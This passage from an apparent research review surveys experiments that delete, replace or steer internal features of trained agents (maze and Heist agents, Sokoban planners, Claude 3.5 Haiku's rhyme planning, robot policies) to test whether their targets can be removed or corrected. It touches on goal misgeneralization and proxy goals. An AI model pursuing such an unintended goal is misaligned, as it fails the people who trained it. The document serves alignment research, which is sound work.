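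Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of the result with the yellow gem. The images may partly explain the difference. Each object occupied 16 by 16 pixels in Brown and Young's mazes, while the agent saw at most a few coloured pixels in the largest of Langosco and colleagues' mazes. The cross was the most influential feature and black was the least. Whether colour or shape mattered more also depended on the goal. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on another red shape strongly preferred red objects.

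Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. One agent, trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, learned to value crosses but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Across the two-stage agents, a colour or shape that had appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than in comparable agents that had never trained on it.

When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and weakened learning about the new one. For example, agents that had already learned to pursue one red object valued red even more after retraining on a red cross, but they valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Order therefore mattered for goals that shared a feature, but Brown and Young found no strong order effects for goals that did not.

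### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young's model, which they call latent policy gradients, predicts an agent's preferences from the sequence of goals it trained on. It describes each agent with just ten adjustable numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes in the tests. These numbers determine a value for each colour and shape, and the value of an object is the sum of the two. If a maze contains a single object of value $v$, the predicted probability that the agent reaches it is

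$$\frac{e^v}{1+e^v}.$$

The model then simulates training by repeatedly adjusting the ten numbers to make the agent more likely to reach its goal. An extra term keeps the goal's value from growing without limit. If the goal is the only object in the maze, the simulated training stops when the goal's value reaches a fixed level. Features that are easier for the network to learn receive a larger share of each increase.

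A simplified version shows how this produces the observed effects. Suppose that all values start at zero, training raises the goal's value to 3, and shape gets twice as much of the increase as colour. An agent trained on a red diamond ends up with a value of 1 for red and 2 for diamonds. If it retrains on a red cross, the new goal already has a value of 1 because it is red, so training adds only 2 more, of which red gets 0.67 and the cross gets 1.33.

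| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.67 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.67 | 0 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The values for blue and diamonds persist in the last row because nothing in the second stage lowers them. The middle rows show the order effect, since whichever shape comes second gets the smaller value. In the full model, training on one feature can also raise or lower the value of another, as sometimes happened in the experiments.

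Brown and Young measured the model's error using KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. When they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training and used it to predict the choices of agents with two, the error was 0.185, compared with 0.264 for a version that considered only the last goal and 0.378 for treating every outcome as equally likely. The agents' earlier training evidently helps to predict their preferences. The order of training helps less, since a version that ignored it did almost as well as the full model when both were fitted to all the agents (0.153 compared with 0.151).

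Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, which is a weakness given how much the seed affected Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents. They argue that their many combinations of goals partly make up for this. That is reasonable for the average effects, but any one agent's preferences might change if it were retrained with a different seed.

In the simplified version of the model, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross gives a red ring a value of 1.67 and a blue cross a value of 1.33, so it would usually choose the ring. Without the value for red, it would usually choose the blue cross. But the model's ten numbers come from fitting it to behaviour and don't correspond to known parts of the network, which has 4.8 million weights. An experimenter would still have to find a feature in the network to delete, which Brown and Young did not try to do.

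Deleting the feature for black would distinguish blinding from devaluing better than deleting the one for red, because the walls in these mazes are also black. An agent that could no longer detect black would probably run into walls, while one that had only stopped valuing black objects would still find its way around the walls.

Retraining on a new goal is not a reliable substitute for removal, because the old preferences can persist. A possible remedy is to keep the old target present but unrewarded during the second stage. In the simulated training, this lowers the target's value, because the agent does better by ignoring it.

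### Cues that select a target

An attribute can also influence where an agent goes without belonging to its destination. Instructions are the clearest examples. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator* studies a small network on the MiniGrid memory task, in which the agent sees either a ball or a key at the start and must later go to the matching object. The first object indicates which target to pursue, but the agent does not have to return to it.

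In other cases, nobody designed the cue. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) trained agents in a simple environment with several possible goals, only some of which could be specified explicitly by conditioning the agent on them. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the goals, and the researchers often could not explain why an agent chose one over another. They suggest that subtle features of the environment act as unintended instructions, which they call implicit goal conditioning, and they tried to identify the features that lead an agent to pursue each goal.

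Implicit conditioning is a plausible explanation, but unexplained choices are only weak evidence for it. An agent that samples its actions at random from a probability distribution might choose differently in the same maze by chance. To check, an experimenter could run the agent many times from the same starting position. If it nearly always made the same choice, but chose differently in other mazes, some feature of the maze would have to be responsible. The experimenter could then change one feature at a time to find out which.

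Even then, the feature might not be a selector. Moving one target further away can change an agent's choice just by making that target less attractive, which might also explain the maze mouse's apparent extra interest in nearby cheese. A selector should change the agent's choice even when it doesn't affect the distance to the targets, the routes or the rewards.

The choice of target can also be stored in the weights, with no cue in the input. *Looking for Goal Representations in an RL Agent*, an online post, describes an agent that collects keys on a small grid. Its training alternated between short phases, with the main reward given for blue keys in one and purple keys in the next. By the end of each phase, the agent mostly picked up the right colour. At first it had needed longer than one phase to learn either task, so it must have reused something it had already learned in the later switches.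 Both phases used the same kind of grid, so only the weights could determine which colour the agent pursued. The author hoped to find where the network stores the choice and edit it so that the agent would collect a colour it had never trained on, but the post reports no such edit.

### Identifiers, selectors and triggers

An attribute of the input can therefore have at least three roles in an agent's behaviour. As an identifier, it marks the thing the agent is heading for. As a selector, it determines which target the agent pursues. And as a plain trigger, it sets off an action without determining where the agent is going, as when a nearby saw makes a CoinRun character jump. These roles lead to different predictions about removal:

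| Role | Example | Effect of moving the attribute | Predicted effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The yellow of the gem | The agent goes to the new location | The agent goes to something else it values, or has nothing to pursue |
| Selector | A ball or key shown as an instruction | The agent still goes to the same target | The agent can reach every target but no longer chooses according to the cue |
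| Trigger | A saw that sets off a jump | The agent jumps somewhere else | The agent stops jumping there but keeps the same destination |

The predictions assume that the edit removes only the attribute and that the network has no second copy of it. For a selector, replacement would again be better evidence than deletion, because deletion might leave the agent choosing at random or always going to the same target. If the signal for "ball" is replaced with the signal for "key", the agent should go competently to the key.

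Triggers most resemble the spurious cues in classifiers, because the attribute leads directly to an output. Deleting a misleading trigger could fix an agent that jumped at harmless shadows, for example. But it would not correct a proxy goal, because the agent would still head for the wrong place.

A cue that chooses between targets is easy to mistake for a goal. Suppose an agent goes to the ball or the key as instructed, and deleting the instruction makes it always go to the key. To check whether the ball is still one of its targets, the experimenter could put the edited agent in a maze with a ball and no key. If the agent goes straight to the ball, the ball is still a target, and the edit removed only the signal that used to select it.

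## Agents with several targets or an internal plan

Eleven channels in the maze network tracked the cheese, so Mini and colleagues had specific channels to edit. A network that pursues several targets in turn might not keep them in separate channels. The later study of a maze game with keys, a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, examined how such a network chooses between its targets in Heist, another Procgen game. The agent collects up to three keys on the way to a gem, and each key opens a lock of its own colour. The locks fix the order: blue key, green key, red key, gem.

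The author used PPO to train a network with five convolutional layers, like Hilton and colleagues' CoinRun network, until the agent had mastered the game. The author then built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one of the four objects in each arm. The agent took the blue key first 93% of the time, although the key had nothing to open and the agent could have gone straight to the gem. The Keys and Chests agent also collected keys it couldn't use.

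### One set of channels for every object

To find out how the network represents the next object, the author let the agent walk once through a T-shaped maze and recorded the activations four times at every step, once with each of four objects at the end of the arm. The same channels responded to all four objects, but at different levels. The four sets of levels rose and fell almost in parallel, with average correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 in two of the later convolutional layers.

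These layers therefore have no "blue key" channel to delete. Zeroing a shared channel would disturb the pursuit of every object. Sparse autoencoders sometimes separate features that share activations, but when the author trained five of them on each of two layers, single sparse features still covered several objects. The first layer does have channels that detect one kind of object, including five for blue keys and three for the gem. Deleting the blue-key detectors might stop the agent from detecting that key, but the author does not report trying it.

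### Removing a place from consideration

The shared channels also map where the agent still has to go. Their activations were strongly negative along those parts of the maze and rose to nearly zero around an object once the agent had collected it. Over one episode, the average activation of one channel rose from −12.6 to −0.8.

The author used this pattern to test a removal in the cross maze, setting the activations to zero in three of the four arms. The walls were unchanged and the agent could still walk anywhere, but it went to the remaining arm every time. When the author shuffled the objects among the arms, the agent again stayed out of the zeroed arms, whichever object lay in them. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this behavior.

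When the blue key moved to a new arm, the edit's effect stayed with the old arm. If the edit had made the agent value blue keys less, the effect would have moved with the key. Zero is roughly the value that a region has after the agent has emptied it, so the edit probably makes an arm look already emptied. At the fork with the cheese and the corner, the equivalent edit would remove the agent's information about where the cheese is, without changing how much the agent values it.

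The author describes the negative values both as holding back objects the agent will need later and as marking places worth visiting. Removing the values favours the second description, because if they had been holding the agent back from an arm, zeroing them should have drawn it in.

The edit still retargets the agent, which goes competently to an object it would normally leave for later. Designers who wanted the agent to get the gem could zero the three arms with keys. But they would have to know where the keys were and choose the regions again for every maze, and the agent would go back to preferring the blue key as soon as they stopped.

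### Adding one number to a whole layer

A cruder edit, adding the same number to every activation in a layer, also redirected the agent. In a late convolutional layer, the agent took the green key first 94% of the time with 4.8 added, and the red key first 52% of the time with 5.8 subtracted. It could still navigate, though it more often collected nothing when the offsets were extreme.

The author's explanation is that raising the activations imitates a later stage of the game. Suppose a channel averages −12 when the blue key is next, −8 for the green key, −4 for the red key and −1 for the gem. Adding 4 at the start turns −12 into −8, the value later layers normally receive after the agent has collected the blue key, so the agent heads for the green one.

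On this account, adding 8 should send the agent to the red key and adding 11 should send it to the gem. The real network behaved differently. In that layer, the agent turned to the red key when the author lowered the activations, and offsets sent it to the gem at most 3% of the time. The author is unsure why lowering them has this effect and suggests some kind of wraparound. In an earlier layer, adding 0.3 sent the agent to the red key 75% of the time. The highest rate for the gem was 50%, from an offset in the first layer. Someone who wanted to send the agent to a particular object would have to find the right layer and offset by trial and error.

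The author also warns that the offsets push the network into abnormal states, so they may not work through the mechanism that normally selects a target. In a related test, the author set single points in single channels to chosen values, and most of the values that redirected the agent were well beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. Zeroing an arm is better evidence because zero is an ordinary value, although normal play would rarely produce a zeroed arm with a key still in it. All of these results come from one small network, mostly at a single point in its training.

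### A plan spread over the squares

Each object in the cross maze was in its own arm, so ruling out an arm also ruled out its object. When two routes lead to the same outcome, ruling out one might change only the route the agent takes. Experiments on the puzzle game Sokoban come close to testing this.

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four marked squares in an 8 by 8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues studied an agent whose network has three layers, which run three times before each move and carry activations over to the next move. The network has no built-in model of the game. They wanted to know whether it had learned to plan anyway, meaning that it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and acts on the result.

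The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. The correct answer depends on what the agent does later, so they could label the squares only after an episode had ended.

A probe given only the 32 activations at a square did far better than one given the same part of the board. When the researchers drew the probes' predictions for all the squares, the arrows usually formed connected paths, including routes from boxes to marked squares. When they made the agent wait for five moves before acting, the predictions became more accurate during the wait, as one would expect if the network was still improving its plan.

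### Writing "never" on the short route

To find out whether the agent acts on these predictions, Bush and colleagues edited them. A probe scores an answer $k$ by multiplying the activations $g$ at a square by a vector $w_k$. The researchers added that vector to the activations:

$$g' = g + w_k.$$

The probe's score for $k$ then rises from $w_k \cdot g$ to $w_k \cdot g + |w_k|^2$, so the edit always pushes the probe's answer for the square towards $k$.

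The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, which the agent normally solves by the short route. The routes were for walking to the boxes in some levels and for pushing one box to a marked square in others. At every step, they added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the direction leading along it, and they stopped adding this second vector once the agent had made that move.

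The edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, the researchers repeated it with vectors of similar size from untrained probes. The table shows average success rates over five probes, with standard deviations:

| Edited route | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's walk | Trained probe | 94.6% (±0.5) | 90.1% (±1.9) | 98.8% (±0.0) |
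| Agent's walk | Random probe | 33.7% (±32.7) | 29.8% (±36.8) | 27.8% (±37.9) |
| Box's path | Trained probe | 56.2% (±1.4) | 72.7% (±1.1) | 80.6% (±2.4) |
| Box's path | Random probe | 31.5% (±13.9) | 30.9% (±25.8) | 4.1% (±5.4) |

Random vectors sometimes worked too, but their success rate varied enormously between probes. Perhaps almost any disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. The result for boxes is clearest in the third layer, where random vectors hardly ever worked.

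In every successful run in the table, the agent's plan changed but its target stayed the same, and all four boxes still reached marked squares.

What counts as an agent's target depends on how specifically one describes it. In one unedited example, the agent switched which marked square it planned to move the left-most box to. Its target changed during planning if the target was to get that box to a particular square, but not if it was to get every box onto a marked square.

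### How plans grow and get pruned

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a network of the same design builds its plans. Of its 96 channels, 59 hold pieces of a plan. In one of these "path channels", for example, a high activation at a square means that the agent will push a box to the right from there.

Some of the network's weights start short path segments at the boxes and the agent, and others start them at the marked squares. Further weights extend the segments one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares, until they meet. Walls produce negative activations. If a path runs into a wall, the weights that extended it carry the negative values back along it and erase its last few steps, so another path can form. When two directions compete at the same square, the stronger one suppresses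 the other.

To test the pruning, the researchers made the negative activations at a wall positive, and the network then planned a path straight through it. So removing an obstacle's signal gave the agent a bad route to the same place, much as deleting the buzzsaw feature did in CoinRun.

They also removed the stored plan by setting the path channels' previous values to zero at each step and letting the network recompute them from the current picture. This cut the proportion of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 random path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels edited doesn't fully explain the difference. The agent is worse at Sokoban without its stored plan, but nothing indicates that it starts to pursue a different goal.

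The 37 other channels include eight that mainly record where things are, especially the marked squares. The network receives the marked squares as input again at every step, so zeroing the channels removed only its memory of them. The small effect of zeroing therefore doesn't show that the agent can do without this information.

### A preference without a feature

Each move in Sokoban reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, and the agent normally takes the shorter of two routes. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels do not encode the length of a plan, so they contain no length feature that an experimenter could delete. The agent usually takes the shorter path because the network extends every path at the same speed, so the shorter one connects first.

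In one experiment, the network started with two partly built plans for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both plans needed two more squares, the network chose the longer one. When the longer plan needed three more squares and the shorter plan needed two, the network chose the shorter one. The agent's preference for short routes is therefore a by-product of how the network searches. No feature represents this preference, so deleting a feature could not remove it cleanly.

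Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. They also argue that the path channels act somewhat like a value function, because they carry positive and negative signals that determine which route the network chooses. The evidence for search is strong. They acknowledge that the comparison with a value function is looser, because the activations don't reflect the penalty for each move.

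The agent seems to target the marked squares partly because certain weights start paths there. If so, retargeting it would require making paths start from something else, such as a square of another colour. Neither team reports trying this, and neither agent is known to have a proxy goal, so the experiments show how to change a plan but not how to correct a target.

One of the edits improved the agent. Hilton and colleagues had left open whether editing a trained network could do anything but harm. The Sokoban network was trained on small grids, and in larger ones its plans faded before they reached the far end. It could solve a zigzag puzzle up to 15 squares wide. Taufeeque and colleagues then multiplied the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2. This edit let the network solve the puzzle at widths up to 25 but did not change its target.

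### Removing a planned rhyme

Experimenters can also remove either a step in a language model's plan or the requirement behind it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, writes rhyming couplets. In one couplet, the first line is about a carrot and ends with "grab it", and the model ends the second with "rabbit". The second line must both rhyme with the first and make sense after it. The researchers had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought.

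Features for possible rhyming words became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that the model ended the line with "habit" when the researchers suppressed the feature for "rabbit", and with "jaguar" when they instead suppressed a feature for words that rhyme with "it".

Suppressing "rabbit" is like blocking the short route in Sokoban, since the model found another word that rhymed. Suppressing the rhyme feature removed the requirement to rhyme, or at least the model's ability to apply it. "A starving jaguar" still makes sense, so the requirement that the line make sense seems to have remained.

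The result with "jaguar" leaves the same uncertainty as hiding the cheese did. The model may have stopped trying to rhyme, or it may have lost the information about which sound to match. Replacing the sound is a better test. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that steering open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion weights towards a different rhyme at the end of the first line made them rhyme with the new sound. They were evidently still rhyming, so features of this kind probably represent the sound to match rather than the goal of rhyming.

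It is less clear that models compose the rest of the line to suit the rhyme. Steering also changed the words in the middle of the line, but the new words made the steered models no more likely to produce the new rhyme than the original words did. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts a model as planning only if its representation of a later word affects both whether that word appears and which words lead up to it. Some models do this in simple cases. For example, a feature for "accountant" makes a model write "an" instead of "a" beforehand, and deleting such features changes the output. In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early but seldom planned far ahead.

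Other attempts to reproduce the finding have had mixed results. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning circuits in other language models that resemble those in Haiku. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in three model families, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. In the other models, removing the information from the line break should therefore make little difference.

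*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested how much the result depends on details of the edit. When the researchers steered open models towards a word throughout the second line, the word appeared in 1,545 lines, but it was the first word in 1,540 of them and the steering never changed the rhyme. The best edit strength ranged from 1 to 25 across cases, and swapping a single feature could change the measured effect from 3.5 times to 33,860 times. The experiment on Haiku, in which steering worked only at the line break, is still a good illustration of removing part of a plan, but it is weak evidence about what the same edit would do in another model.

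### Feature removal in robot policies

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied five robot policies, which are networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as to put the soup in the basket, and produce movements of a robot arm. The networks learned from demonstrations rather than from reward. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features linked to concepts such as "open", "push" and "bowl", deleted them one at a time and recorded how often the robot still completed its task.

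Depending on the network, deleting a feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task. The researchers think this is because the networks spread each concept over several features. In two networks, however, in most layers of the part that produces movements, at least 40% of deletions cut the success rate by 50 percentage points or more.

Neither result shows what the robot was pursuing, because reaching for the wrong object and stopping halfway both count as failures. The researchers report that in two of the networks, SmolVLA and X-VLA, the robot either completed the task after a deletion or failed with a partial reach. They don't report a robot that lost a feature and then competently did something else. This evidence suggests that removing features changed whether the robot succeeded, but not what it was trying to do.

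The choice of feature also mattered. In a network called π0.5, deleting features chosen for their link to a concept left the success rate at 93%, while deleting features chosen for their correlation with the arm's movements lowered it by 14 percentage points. The second kind of feature mostly tracks what the motors are doing, so the drop looks like a loss of skill.

### Replacing a robot's activations

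Replacing activations had a much more specific effect than deleting them. Grant and colleagues recorded the activations in two late layers of π0.5's movement network during one task and inserted them during another. The arm's movements then resembled those of the recorded task more than those of the current one in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. Random activations of the same size did not have this effect. The effect was weaker in some other networks, such as SmolVLA, where the figure was 52.1%.

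On a real arm, the copied activations made the robot stack blocks, the recorded task, in all 26 trials where it should have moved a soft toy to a bowl. In the other direction, they made it perform the recorded task in 18 of 26 trials. Without the copied activations, the robot never switched tasks.

The copied activations seem to carry a movement to a fixed point in space rather than retarget the arm to an object. When the object was moved 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials. It closed on empty air, or picked up the wrong block if one was there. An agent whose target was the object would have reached for the new position.

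Grant and colleagues conclude that the networks learn movements tied to absolute coordinates. The copying experiment alone doesn't establish this for a robot in normal use, because activations recorded with an object in one place will reflect that place. Without the copied activations, the arm went to the object in its new position. An existing benchmark that shifts objects in simulation gives better support. On it, π0.5's success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38%.

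An edit to the part of the network that processes language came closer to changing the target. The researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless filler in scenes that allowed several tasks. They then added a single direction, which they had computed from the difference between the activations for the real instruction and those for the filler:

| Condition in π0.5 | Chosen task completed |
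|---|---|
| Real instruction | 139 of 150 |
| Filler alone | 12 of 150 |
| Filler plus the direction for the chosen task | 113 of 150 |
| Filler plus a random direction of the same size | 6 of 150 |
| Filler plus an edit for a different task | 2 of 150 |

The direction acts as a selector, like the ball or key that indicates which object the MiniGrid agent should find. Similar edits worked in three of the other networks, though some needed a separate change for each word position. The edits did not work in OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate part for language.

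The researchers computed each edit from runs in which the robot was already doing the task, in the same scene where they used the edit. They did not test whether an edit could override a competing instruction, which would be closer to correcting a robot that was pursuing the wrong goal.
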